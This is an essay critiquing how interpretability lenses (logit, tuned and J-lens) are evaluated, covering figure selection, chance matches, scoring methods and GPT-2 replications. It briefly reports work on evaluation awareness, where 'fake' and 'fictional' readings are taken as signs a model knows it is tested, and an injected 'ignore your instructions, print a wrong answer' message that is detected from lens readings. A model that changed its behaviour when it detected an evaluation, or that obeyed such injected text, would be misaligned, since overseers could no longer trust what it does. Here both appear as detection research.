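The side-by-side figure in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares three lenses on six prompts: a question with a hidden step, a multilingual prompt, a sum, a poem, a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters. For each lens, the figure shows the top token at every layer from the early middle of the network upwards, and hovering over a cell shows the top ten. Gurnee and colleagues say they chose the prompts to illustrate two failures. The logit lens degrades in earlier layers, and the tuned lens skips to the output, which it was trained to predict.

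On the Mars question, the one with a hidden step, the J-lens reads "Mars" before "red", the logit lens gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the lower layers, and the tuned lens goes straight to "red". This is good evidence that the lenses can differ in this way on Sonnet 4.5, because one clear example is enough to show that a difference is possible, however the researchers found it.

On this prompt, the logit lens also shows "Mars" in the upper layers, so the J-lens isn't the only tool that finds the hidden step. The J-lens does better in lower layers, where it gives readable words, including "color". But "color" is a weaker finding than "Mars", because anyone who knows that the answer is "red" could guess it. The gap between the lenses varies widely on the other prompts. On the multilingual prompt, both show "opposite" and then "big" or "large", and the J-lens shows "Chinese" one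 layer earlier. On the protein and face prompts, the logit lens output is mostly noise throughout.

The figure can't show how often such differences occur. If Gurnee and colleagues had drawn the six prompts at random from a large set, and the J-lens had come out ahead on all six, we could be fairly confident that it would do so on more than 60 percent of the set. At a rate of 60 percent, six out of six would happen less than 5 percent of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). But if someone picks the best six of 600 prompts, the rate could be 1 percent and the figure would look the same. There is no reason to think the rate is that low, but the evidence for how often the J-lens comes out ahead has to come from the scored comparison on many prompts that follows the figure.

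Two other choices affect how the lenses look. The figure starts in the early middle of the network, which leaves out most of the layers where the J-lens is about as noisy as the logit lens. It also prints only one token per layer, which hides some of the tuned lens's readings. Gurnee and colleagues report that "Mars", "big" and "nine" appear in those readings at some layers, but rank below the tuned lens's predictions of the output. Readers who never hover over the cells will think the tuned lens missed these words entirely.

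The figure also cannot show whether Sonnet 4.5 uses "Mars" to get "red", because the same column of words could appear if the model computed the colour another way.

### How many fitting words to expect by chance

A grid gives its reader many opportunities to find a fitting word. Suppose that someone looks at 25 layers, 20 positions and the top ten tokens in each cell:

25 × 20 × 10 = 5,000 slots

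Suppose also that 50 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would seem apt to this reader. For the question about Mars, they might include "planet", "orbit", "rover" and "rust". If the lens filled every slot with a random token, one slot in a thousand would hold an apt word, and the grid would contain five on average. The chance of finding none would be about 0.7 percent.

Printing only the top token reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The figure then has 500 slots and a 39 percent chance of containing at least one apt word. Someone who tries five prompts has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one, and can then show the prompt that produced it.

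Searching for a particular word has the same problem. In the interactive viewer that Gurnee and colleagues built, the user can pin any token and see its rank in every cell. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and random ranks in 500 cells, a given token's best rank would be around 100. So a pinned word that reaches rank 80 somewhere in the grid means very little, even though that rank is near the top of the vocabulary.

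Real readings don't behave like random draws, partly because lenses are biased towards some tokens. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues compared the logit lens's average output with the model's, and found a KL divergence of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits. If the bias is towards words like "not" and "more", apt words will be rarer than the calculation suggests. The prompt's own words may also still affect the activations, so a prompt that mentions planets may make words like "orbit" more common than the calculation suggests.

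The second reason is that neighbouring cells aren't independent. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so a word that appears at one layer is likely to appear at the next. Suppose apt words always came in runs of ten layers. The average would still be five per grid, or half a run. About 61 percent of grids would have no apt words, and the other 39 percent would have at least ten, compared with about 3 percent if the draws were independent. So "Mars" in ten successive layers of a column may be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Variants of a word also inflate the count, because "Mars", "mars" and "Mars" with a leading space can be three separate tokens.

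Real readings give a better estimate of the chance level. Someone who hasn't seen the grid writes a list of apt words from the question alone. The researcher counts how many slots these words fill in that question's grid, then does the same for the grids of 199 other prompts, using the same number of layers, positions and tokens. Suppose the question's own grid has 12 hits and the others average 4. The chance level is then about 4, and only the excess of 8 needs explaining. If 4 of the other grids also have 12 or more hits, the question's grid is among the top 5 of 200, which is fairly unusual but not extraordinary. We don't need to model runs or the tokens that the lens returns most often, because the other grids come from the same lens and contain both.

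The reader has to write the list before looking at the grid. Otherwise the list will contain words that happened to be in that grid, and the other grids will score lower for that reason. The choice of other prompts also matters, as it does with shuffled missing steps, because other questions about planets give a harder comparison than recipes do.

### Fragments and generous readers

The calculation assumed that a word is either on the list or not, but readers accept looser matches, especially with pieces of words. The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can't list the full name of a concept that takes several tokens. On a transcript about blackmail, its top entries included "black" and "ext". On a question with photosynthesis as its hidden step, the closest entry was "phot".

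Reading "black" as "blackmail" was probably right in this case. Gurnee and colleagues also built a variant, the template lens, with a direction for each of roughly 12,700 common words, and at the same layer and position it gave "blackmail" in full. The template lens has weaknesses, some of which the tuned lens shares, but it provides a check that doesn't depend on the reader completing the word. Without such a check, "black" could just as well be the start of "blackout" or "blackberry", or simply the colour, and "phot" could be the start of "photograph".

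Counting fragments as hits also raises the number of hits expected by chance. If each of the 50 apt words adds one fragment, the random grid contains ten hits on average instead of five. The researcher can still count fragments, but should decide which ones count before looking, and count them in the comparison grids too.

### Patterns that hold in only one dataset

A pattern can be far stronger than chance and still disappear on a different kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, an early language model from Google, and described it in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For individual neurons in the final layer, they looked for the sentences that activated each one most strongly. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, they were about historical events and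 began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket. A researcher who had used only one of these datasets would have labeled the neuron confidently, but the label would have depended on which dataset they used.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Some sets were the top sentences for a neuron, some were the top sentences for a random direction in the same space, and others were random sentences. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which dataset it came from but not which of the three kinds it was.

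| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The third row shows that the annotators were seeing real resemblances among top sentences, not just imagining patterns. But top sentences resemble one another as often for a random direction as for a neuron, so a clear pattern isn't evidence that the neuron has a special meaning.

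Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest in any direction tend to be close together and have something in common. The datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest sentences in one dataset have little in common with the furthest in another. The annotators' habits also played a part. One found 40 patterns in 25 directions, while another found 30 in 52.

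Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked, for each pair of a neuron and a word, whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, this was true of 23 to 30 percent of pairs, compared with 1.7 percent by chance, but it was true in all four datasets for only 1.9 percent. Most patterns found in one dataset therefore didn't hold in all four. Still, 1.9 percent is far more than chance would produce in four datasets at once, so some directions do seem to have a general meaning.

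Bolukbasi and colleagues studied lists of sentences for a neuron, whereas a lens gives lists of words for an activation, but the same problem arises when someone interprets a word by the prompts on which it appears. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, take "fake" and "fictional" in some J-lens readings as signs that the model recognises that it is being evaluated. Their experiments removing the corresponding directions also support this interpretation. A figure made only from evaluation transcripts would not be enough to establish it, because "fake" might also appear when the model reads about forged paintings or invented characters. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets, which for a lens means including texts where the word should appear for a different reason.

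### Two papers that limit their own lists

Token lists can still be useful if the writer explains how they were chosen and what they are meant to show. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) addresses the problem that the logit lens often gives the same common words for different prompts. On Phi-2, a small open model, the top words for both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" include "not" and "more". Tuomi subtracts one prompt's activation from the other's and applies the unembedding to the difference. The list then begins with words such as "fried", "crispy" and "delicious".

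These lists look much more meaningful than the originals, but Tuomi says that they are the most illustrative of several hundred readings, that the prompts are hand-made and that "coherence is judged by inspection". These warnings matter because small changes to a prompt can change the lists. Lowercasing the first letter of the second prompt moved the highest-ranked food word at layer 20 from rank 3 to rank 12. A figure of the top ten tokens would therefore include a food word for one pair of prompts but not for another that differs only by a capital letter. The effect was gone at layer 24, so whether anyone noticed it would depend on which layer was shown.

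Tuomi also has a way to check whether a word at the top of a list stands out from chance. With 50,000 token directions, one of them will lie fairly close to any vector, even a random one. Tuomi measures closeness by f, the squared cosine of the angle between the vector and the token's direction, and estimates the level that the best token would reach by chance:

f* = 2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V))

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and d is the number of entries in the vector. For Phi-2, the threshold is 0.89 percent. At the word "dog" in layer 5, "fried" ranked first with only 0.6 percent, which is below the threshold. It could rank first because the lens's score also depends on the length of the token's direction, which can raise the score of a token that isn't especially well aligned. Later, at the word "was", "delicious" reached 1.9 percent, about twice the threshold. A trained probe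 could still tell the two dogs apart at the word "dog", so the distinction was present there even though "fried" was weak evidence of it.

The exact words can also be an accident of training, so an especially fitting word might not appear if the model were trained again. Tuomi read four contrasts, such as "hot" and "cold", in five copies of a small Pythia model that differed only in their random starting weights. Between copies, the top-ten lists overlapped by an average of 0.08, where 1 would mean identical lists, so two lists typically shared one or two words. Yet in all 20 combinations of copy and contrast, anchor words for the right concept scored higher than those for its opposite. Tuomi therefore advises checking the distinction with anchor words or an intervention rather than relying on which tokens come first.

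In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) limit their lists of top tokens mainly by using the same display rule for all five models. They study reasoning models that make mistakes when a maths problem includes an irrelevant detail, and they extract two directions from the models' activations. One comes from the tokens where the detail most affects the model's predictions, and the other from averages over whole solutions. To see which words each direction corresponds to, they apply the unembedding at 75 percent of the model's depth, average the scores over three neighbouring layers and print the highest-ranked tokens without filtering them or removing duplicates.

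The first direction gives fairly readable lists. In the smallest model the top four tokens are "also", "given", "mention" and "additionally". In another model they are four variants of "given" that differ only in capitals and leading spaces. Fu and colleagues also print the tokens for the second direction, which in the smallest model are "OCR", "ird", "$#" and "nevertheless". They judge by eye which tokens are interpretable and put those in bold, but the reader can still see the others.

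With a fixed rule, researchers can't choose a flattering layer for each model, but they can still choose a flattering rule, so it helps that Fu and colleagues also print lists from 25 and 50 percent of the depth. At 25 percent, even the first direction in the smallest model gives words such as "Worlds" and "now", which have no obvious connection to added details. Fu and colleagues call the lists "descriptive vocabulary projections" and use them only to suggest what the directions might do. "Also" and "given" suggested that the first direction makes the model work irrelevant details into its solution. The researchers tested this separately by editing the model and comparing its solutions.

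### Exploring with figures

Someone might object that all these precautions would spoil figures as a tool for exploration. Researchers look at grids to find out what is worth testing, and hand-picked prompts are often better for that than random web pages, which may contain no hidden step. Gurnee and colleagues encourage readers to play with their viewer to build an intuition for the readings, and public J-lens readings are available for open models too. Browsing readings can turn up words that few people would have thought to look for, such as "halfway" while a model counts to five.

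A researcher who had to write down every hypothesis before looking at a reading would miss most of the interesting ones. The problem comes when the researcher also uses the figure that suggested a hypothesis as evidence for it. A researcher who notices the token "halfway" on one prompt can look for it on fifty new counting tasks and on fifty tasks of similar length that involve no counting. The paper can still include the original figure to show where the idea came from.

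### An honest figure

For a figure comparing two lenses, the researcher should start with a set of prompts that matches the claim, such as 200 questions with one unstated step, and draw perhaps twelve of them at random. Fu and colleagues set a good example when they compared solutions from edited and unedited models. They used a shuffle with a fixed seed to pick 20 problems for each of 25 combinations of model and dataset, and did not filter them by whether the answers were correct or the edit had helped. Publishing the seed lets anyone check that the sample came from the shuffle, but the researcher still has to choose the seed before looking at the readings.

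Before drawing the prompts, the researcher also fixes the layers, the position and the number of tokens to show, which is the same for every lens. Showing both the top token and the top ten is useful, because "Mars" is not the tuned lens's top token but may be in its top ten. All twelve prompts go into the figure, including those on which the new lens gives nonsense. If there is only room for four, they should be the first four drawn, with the rest in an appendix.

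Raters can then judge the lists without knowing which lens produced them. They see the question and the lists in random order, and mark any word that names a step needed to reach the answer. This is better than asking whether a list looks meaningful, because a list of planet words can look meaningful without containing the step. Some of the lists should come from other questions as a control, like the random sentences in the BERT study. If raters find a step in 55 percent of the J-lens lists, 45 percent of the logit-lens lists and 15 percent of the lists from other questions, the 15 percent shows how much generous marking contributes to the other two figures.

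When raters compare two lists, each pair should appear in both orders. Fu and colleagues did this with a language model as the judge, asking which of two solutions spent less of its reasoning on an irrelevant detail. For one edit, the judge favoured the edited model in both orders on 258 of 500 problems and the unedited model on 22. It gave contradictory answers on 210 when the order changed, and a second judge model did so on 278. With only one order, many of those contradictory answers would have counted as preferences.

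Raters may recognize which lens produced a list even when its name is hidden. Someone who has seen a few grids will suspect that "vah" and "valea" come from the logit lens and that a list headed by the answer comes from the tuned lens. To check for this, the researcher can ask raters to guess the source of each list after judging it. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, people who have never used a lens would make better raters.

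## Scoring a lens by how well it predicts the next token

Researchers can score a lens by how well it agrees with the model's own prediction of the next token, which avoids the need for slow blind raters or lists of apt words. They run the model on text, apply the lens at every layer, and compare the lens's probabilities with the model's final ones. Any text will do, so it is easy to test a lens on millions of tokens. The score measures only the weakest sense of "faithful", that a reading matches the coming output, but people often treat it as a test of whether a lens works at all.

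### Three ways to measure agreement

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words. The model's final probabilities are 0.90 for "the", 0.05 for "Mars" and 0.05 for "red". At a middle layer, a lens gives the same words 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions where the lens and the model have the same top token, so this position counts as a miss. The rank of the output token is the place of the model's top token in the lens's list, which is 2 here. In a real vocabulary, the rank separates a near miss from a token in twenty-thousandth place. KL divergence uses all the probabilities, with p for the model's and q for the lens's:

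KL = Σ p log₂(p/q) = 0.90 log₂(0.90/0.06) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.90) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.04) ≈ 3.3 bits

The lens misses the top token and has a large KL divergence, yet "Mars" may be exactly what the activation carries.

Researchers also report perplexity, which scores predictions against the actual next token in the text rather than against the model's forecast. A perplexity of 20 means the predictions are as uncertain as the roll of a fair 20-sided die.

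These scores are useful for choosing a lens to measure how early a model settles on its answer, because the lens that better predicts the model's output is better for that purpose. Belrose and colleagues define an example's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the model's top prediction stops changing. Pythia 12B tended to learn examples with greater prediction depth later in training. This link was stronger on 8 of 11 tasks when they measured depth with the tuned lens instead of the logit lens.

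### The tuned lens in 2023

Belrose and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of this kind at the time. They tested GPT-NeoX-20B and models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia families. They trained each tuned lens for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The total of 65.5 million tokens is 512 times the J-lens's default sample. They then scored the lenses on 16.4 million tokens of separate text.

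The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family. On Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, it had lower perplexity at every layer, and its results varied less between separately trained models. The improvement was most useful on BLOOM, GPT-Neo and OPT-125M, where the logit lens does badly. Belrose and colleagues also tested BLOOM with and without nostalgebraist's fix of keeping the last layer. The tuned lens did better in both cases, so it does more than that fix.

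On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens was also much less biased than the logit lens, meaning that its average output was much closer to the model's. Belrose and colleagues worried about bias because it makes errors predictable. Someone who knew which tokens the logit lens underrates could bet on those tokens and win. However, low bias alone is easy to achieve, since a lens that gave the model's average distribution at every position would have no bias but would never respond to the text. Testing a lens therefore also requires a position-by-position score, which Belrose and colleagues supply.

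They also tested tuned lenses on layers and models other than the ones they were trained on. A lens trained on one layer usually did only modestly worse on nearby layers. It did worse as the layers' activations differed more in how they varied, which supports the idea that coordinates drift with depth. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further. At worst, its KL divergence from Vicuna's output was 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

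A lens might predict well by relying on features that the model ignores, so Belrose and colleagues ran two causal experiments. In the first, they searched for the direction in the activations that mattered most to the tuned lens. They measured a direction's importance by replacing the activation's component along it with that component's average value, then calculating the KL divergence between the lens's outputs before and after. They repeated the search, each time looking for the most important direction at right angles to those already found, and then erased the same directions inside the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little on the model.

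In their second experiment, they tested whether changing an activation shifts the lens's probabilities the same way it shifts the model's. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most important directions at each layer and replaced the activation's components along them with those from a different text. The two shifts were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

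These experiments are good evidence that the tuned lens relies on directions that affect the output, but they don't show that it labels those directions correctly. Suppose a direction carries "Mars", the later layers use it to produce "red", and the tuned lens reads it as "red". Erasing the direction makes "red" less likely in both the lens and the model, so the lens passes both tests without outputting "Mars".

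In one application, they gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without a message telling it to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. They then tried to detect the message from how the lens's predictions changed across layers. The tuned lens separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly or nearly perfectly on five tasks, and did better than the logit lens on most. They also tested a baseline that used no lens and measured how far a middle-layer activation lay from those of normal prompts. It matched or beat the tuned lens on every task but one, so turning the activations into words added little for detecting the message.

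### The ranking reverses

Gurnee and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on Sonnet 4.5 and added the J-lens. The tuned lens matched the model's output most closely at every depth. The J-lens did worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens. The three lenses gave similar results only in the last few layers, where all of them predict the model's next token.

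The J-lens came last on this measure, a result Gurnee and colleagues call "a feature rather than a defect". The J-lens isn't optimised to predict the output, and on their tests with known hidden steps it came first and the tuned lens last. Their defence is reasonable because those tests are separate evidence, but "feature" is too generous. A lens that gave random words would also agree poorly with the output, so poor agreement is compatible with a good lens but doesn't count in its favour.

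They also looked at where the tuned lens's lead comes from. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's direction for a token was almost the same as the logit lens's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. When they removed the constant b from the tuned lens, its readings became nearly identical to the logit lens's. The matrix A was therefore doing almost nothing in these layers, and the reading was close to

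softmax(W_U norm(h + b))

The tuned lens's whole advantage in these layers comes from the vector b, which is the same for every prompt. A constant can still improve the score considerably. In the three-word vocabulary, suppose the logit lens gives each word a probability of one third, while the model always gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. A suitable constant would cut the KL divergence from 1.0 bits to zero without adding any information about the particular prompt.

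Belrose and colleagues describe a simpler version of their tuned lens that adds a trained constant but has no matrix. Researchers working on other models can use it as a baseline and plot its score beside the full lens's at each layer. The difference between the two scores is what the matrix contributes. At layers where there is no difference, it would be misleading to say that the tuned lens reads activations better than the logit lens does.

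### Regression and the Jacobian

The constant doesn't explain the middle layers, where the tuned lens gives "red" and the J-lens gives "Mars". Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He treats the tuned lens as a form of linear regression. When an activation represents basketball, regression finds the best guess at what the final layer will represent, including whatever the later layers usually compute from basketball. The Jacobian instead measures which outputs would become more likely if a tiny amount of "basketball" were added. Nanda argues that such a small change doesn't trigger the later computation, so the reading stays close to what the activation currently represents.

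The tuned lens isn't quite a regression from one activation to another, because training fits it to output probabilities. But it learns from the same correlations, and a small example shows the difference. Let x be the amount of "Mars" in an activation. It is 2 in one text out of a thousand and 0 in the rest. The later layers pass x along unchanged, and also add some "red":

red = 3 × max(0, x − 1)

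When x is 2, the final vector contains 2 of "Mars" and 3 of "red", so the model outputs "red". Only two cases occur in the data. The amount of "red" is 0 when x is 0 and 3 when x is 2, so regression fits a line with a slope of 1.5. It therefore reads the activation as 2 of "Mars" and 3 of "red", and ranks "red" first. The Jacobian for "red" is 3 in the one text that contains "Mars" and 0 in the other 999, which averages to 0.003. The J-lens therefore reads 2 of "Mars" and 0.006 of "red", and ranks "Mars" first. Regression predicts the output perfectly, while the J-lens gets the output wrong because it ranks the hidden step, "Mars", first.

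The example also suggests that the small nudge is only part of the explanation. In the text about Mars, the step that produces "red" is already active, so even a tiny nudge passes through it. A Jacobian from this text alone would give a reading of 6 for "red" and also put it first. Only averaging over texts where the step is inactive removes the step's contribution. If a later step is active in most texts, the average will include it, and the J-lens will pick up later computation much as regression does.

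### A failed replication on GPT-2

In 2026, a self-described beginner published an online replication that fitted J-lenses to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The replicator concluded that the J-lens doesn't work on either model. AI tools helped write all the code, but it passed two sensible checks. With the identity matrix in place of J, it gave exactly the same readings as the logit lens. The Jacobian it computed also matched the effect of small nudges to the network's activations, with a relative error below one in a million.

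The main test used 60 held-out prompts and compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own top token. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands at early layers and fell to between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers. The replicator counts the remaining layer, layer 0, as a narrow win for the J-lens, but the reported ranks are 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, which would make it a loss.

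The replicator's result agrees with the original paper, in which Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token through most of the network, although the replicator presents it as a direct test of the claim that the J-lens corrects for changes in coordinates. This test can't show whether the J-lens finds hidden steps on GPT-2.

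The replicator's other test, which scored the lenses on tokens one to five places ahead, is closer to what the J-lens is for. The J-lens should have an advantage there because its matrix averages effects on later positions. Nanda attributes most of its lead over the logit lens on the hidden-step tests to those positions. But at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens was behind by 8 to 9 nats at all five distances. Nats measure differences in the natural logarithm of a probability, so 8 nats means the J-lens typically gave the correct token about 3,000 times less probability.

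A gap that large suggests that the J-lens was overconfident as well as wrong. Assigning all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability gives a loss of ln(50,257), or 10.8 nats. If the logit lens's loss was more than about 3 nats, which is likely for a word several places ahead, the J-lens did worse than this uniform guess. It can only have done so by putting nearly all its probability on other tokens. The J-lens isn't fitted to give sensible probabilities for later words, and a score based on log probabilities penalizes it heavily for that. It would be fairer to count how often the later tokens appear in each lens's top ten. The count should include only content words, because many of the later tokens will be words like "of".

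The replicator also sees the larger model's results as a bad sign, because the gap on GPT-2 medium grew with distance, from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to 7.3 for the furthest. But all of these gaps are smaller than the gaps on GPT-2 small, so the same figures could support the opposite conclusion about scale, and two models this small can't establish a trend either way.

One defence of the J-lens, which the replicator also raises, is that the logit lens is unusually strong on GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues write that it works reasonably well on that model, but their tuned lens predicted tokens better there too. The replicator also cites their remark that some results on OPT-125M "did not generalize to other models tested", but that remark is about editing models to make them less toxic.

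If GPT-2's coordinates barely changed between layers, J should be close to the identity matrix, and the two lenses should give similar readings. A strong baseline would therefore explain similar scores more easily than a much worse score for the J-lens. Something else must be distorting the J-lens.

The most likely cause is a few very large values in GPT-2's activations, particularly at the start of a text. When the replicator left out the first 16 positions while computing J, the J-lens's median rank at early layers improved from 8,320 to 1,937 on average. Leaving out 32 improved it to 408. The J-lens still lost at every layer, but its score was still improving at the largest setting, so a better fit may exist. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from leaving out the first several tokens on Sonnet 4.5, so someone following their default recipe would have no reason to expect it to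 matter on GPT-2. The amount of fitting data seems to matter less. Going from 30 to 150 texts barely changed the results, and in Gurnee and colleagues' tests the J-lens needed only ten texts to beat both other lenses.

A research engineer's test on GPT-2 medium, *Anthropic's J-Lens*, supports this diagnosis. The unmodified J-lens again agreed less well with the next token than the logit lens did, even though the fit left out the first 16 positions. A few directions in J amplified the activation about ten times as strongly as the path that passes it along unchanged, which gave too much weight to punctuation and grammar. The engineer's remedy was to add a multiple of the identity matrix:

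(J + λI)h = Jh + λh

Agreement with the output rose steadily as λ increased. This is expected, because the logit lens reads λh as it would h, since normalisation removes any difference in overall size. With a large enough λ, the mixture becomes the logit lens. At layer 12, however, the mixture scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275, so J must have contributed something. But this is a small gain on one model and one measure, with a setting that the logit lens doesn't have, and some of the engineer's samples contained only 32 cases. Another proposal, *R-lens*, is meant to make early-layer readings more faithful by using relevance propagation, which passes credit for an output backwards through the model under separate rules for each type of component.

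The two GPT-2 tests are fairly good evidence that the default J-lens predicts tokens poorly on these models, which is a reason to check the fit before using it on a small model. They are weak evidence against Gurnee and colleagues' main claim, because neither test looked for hidden steps, and models this small may not compute many. Nanda replicated several, but not all, of the original findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, which has 76 times as many parameters as GPT-2 medium. OPT-125M would be a useful next model for testing the claim about coordinates. It is about as small as GPT-2 small, but the logit lens performs poorly on it, so a test there would help separate the effect of model size from the effect of a strong logit-lens baseline.

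### When common tokens win

GPT-2's final normalisation ends by adding a fixed vector β. The logit lens and the J-lens both use that normalisation, so both add the same token scores, W_U β, to every reading, whatever the activation contains. Unlike the tuned lens's b, this bias is part of the model. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, the replicator found a correlation of 0.656 between a token's score in this bias and the logarithm of its frequency. The bias therefore tends to push common tokens up every list, which can raise a lens's next-token score because common tokens are often the correct next token.

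When the replicator kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in J and set the rest to zero, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers of GPT-2 small, up from none. But its top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts. The remaining entries traced back to two of the dimensions where GPT-2's activations are known to be extremely large. A lens built mostly on those dimensions gives nearly the same list of tokens for every prompt.

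This result also weakens the main comparison. If a lens that gives only filler can outscore the logit lens at seven layers, the fact that the logit lens outscores the ordinary J-lens at those layers doesn't show that the logit lens reads more of the activation.

Counting a lens's distinct top tokens takes about a minute and shows whether it gives the same few tokens on most prompts. The count should be compared with the model's own, because the model may also predict "the" on many prompts. If the model has 35 different top tokens on a set of 60 prompts and the lens has nine, the lens probably fails to capture most of what distinguishes the prompts.

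When the replicator subtracted the shared bias from both lenses' scores at layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the logit lens's median rank for the correct token worsened from 43 to 910, so much of its apparent success there had come from the bias. The J-lens's median rank worsened from 2,759 to 40,992, which is worse than the roughly 25,000 that a random ordering would give. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so the shared bias doesn't explain the gap between them. The subtraction makes less sense near the output, where the bias is part of the model's prediction and removing it would reduce even a perfect lens's agreement with the model.

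The most informative check is to include a baseline lens that ranks tokens by frequency and gives the same list for every input. The hundred or so most common words make up about half of ordinary English text, so this baseline would have a median rank of around 100, perhaps better. The J-lens's early ranks on GPT-2 small are in the thousands, which is far worse, and the logit lens's rank of 43 at layer 0 is not clearly better than the baseline. For KL divergence, the equivalent baseline always gives the model's average distribution, and the researcher can report how much each lens improves on it.

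Scoring the lenses separately on prompts where the model's next token is rare makes the difference between a lens and the frequency list clearer. If the researcher keeps only prompts whose next token is outside the thousand most common, the frequency list ranks the correct token 1,001st at best. A lens that does much better on these prompts must be getting information from the activation.

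## Testing whether a lens finds known hidden steps

To test whether a lens finds hidden steps, a researcher needs prompts for which they already know what the model has to work out on the way to its answer. For the earlier question whose answer is "red", the hidden step is "Mars". The researcher applies each lens to the same activation and records how high it ranks "Mars" in the vocabulary. Someone reading the ranked list would see "Mars" at rank 3 but not at rank 20,000.

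Before running any lens, the researcher should write down the hidden step for each prompt, check that the model answers correctly, and choose which token position to read. The position matters because "Mars" may be easy to read at the end of the question but absent near its beginning. Someone who searches every position and keeps the best rank will find more hidden steps with any lens, even a bad one.

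### The area under pass@k

Gurnee and colleagues ran this test in an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They assembled six sets of prompts: multi-hop facts (such as the Mars question), associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic that depends on the order of operations, poetry, and typos. In "(3 + 4) × 2", for example, a model has to compute seven before it can reach 14. In a poem, it may choose a rhyme such as "light" before it starts the line that ends with that word. Every hidden concept is a single-token word that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output.

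The lens is read at one chosen position per prompt. A concept counts as found at k if it is among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts found. The choice of k can change which lens scores higher. In an invented example with four prompts, lens A ranks the hidden concepts 1, 4, 30 and 2,000, and lens B ranks them 1, 10, 300 and 900. Lens A scores higher at k = 100 (75% to 50%), but lens B scores higher at k = 1,000 (100% to 75%).

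| k | Lens A | Lens B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 100% |

Depending on k, lens A wins, lens B wins, or they tie. Gurnee and colleagues therefore plot pass@k against log k and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. Suppose k runs from 1 to 1,000. Each prompt raises the curve from its own rank onwards, so the area is the average over prompts of

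score = 1 − log(rank) / log(1,000), or 0 if the rank is above 1,000

Lens A: (1 + 0.80 + 0.51 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.58

Lens B: (1 + 0.67 + 0.17 + 0.02) / 4 ≈ 0.46

Lens A scores higher even though it misses one concept completely. That seems right for a tool whose users read the top of a list and would not get down to rank 900. On the log scale, falling from rank 1 to rank 10 lowers the score as much as falling from 100 to 1,000. Raising the upper limit on k to 10,000 would change the scores to 0.66 and 0.60 and shrink lens A's lead from 0.11 to 0.07.

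### Results on Sonnet 4.5

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-hop facts and associations and large on the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest and found almost nothing on associations and poetry.

Gurnee and colleagues point out that in those two sets they read the lenses at a full stop and at a line break, where the next token reveals little about the content. A lens trained to predict the next token has nothing useful to predict there. The test only includes concepts that the model is not about to output, so it always puts a lens that reads the coming output at a disadvantage. This makes the test fair for a claim about hidden steps, but not for ranking the three tools in general.

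Across a whole set of multi-hop questions, the logit lens finds the hidden step nearly as well as the J-lens, provided that it can use its best layer. This small gap deserves more attention than it gets, because the J-lens is usually introduced with questions like the one about Mars, and the figures make the logit lens look much worse on them.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the test to compare five recipes for computing the Jacobian, trying each with both a mean and a median. The options included measuring effects on the last or second-to-last layer, letting a nudge change where the model attends or holding attention fixed, and counting effects on the activation's own position, later positions, or both. The scores were fairly similar, but the default recipe, which takes the mean effect on the second-to-last layer, did slightly better than the rest. Its score on these prompts may therefore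 slightly overstate how well it works.

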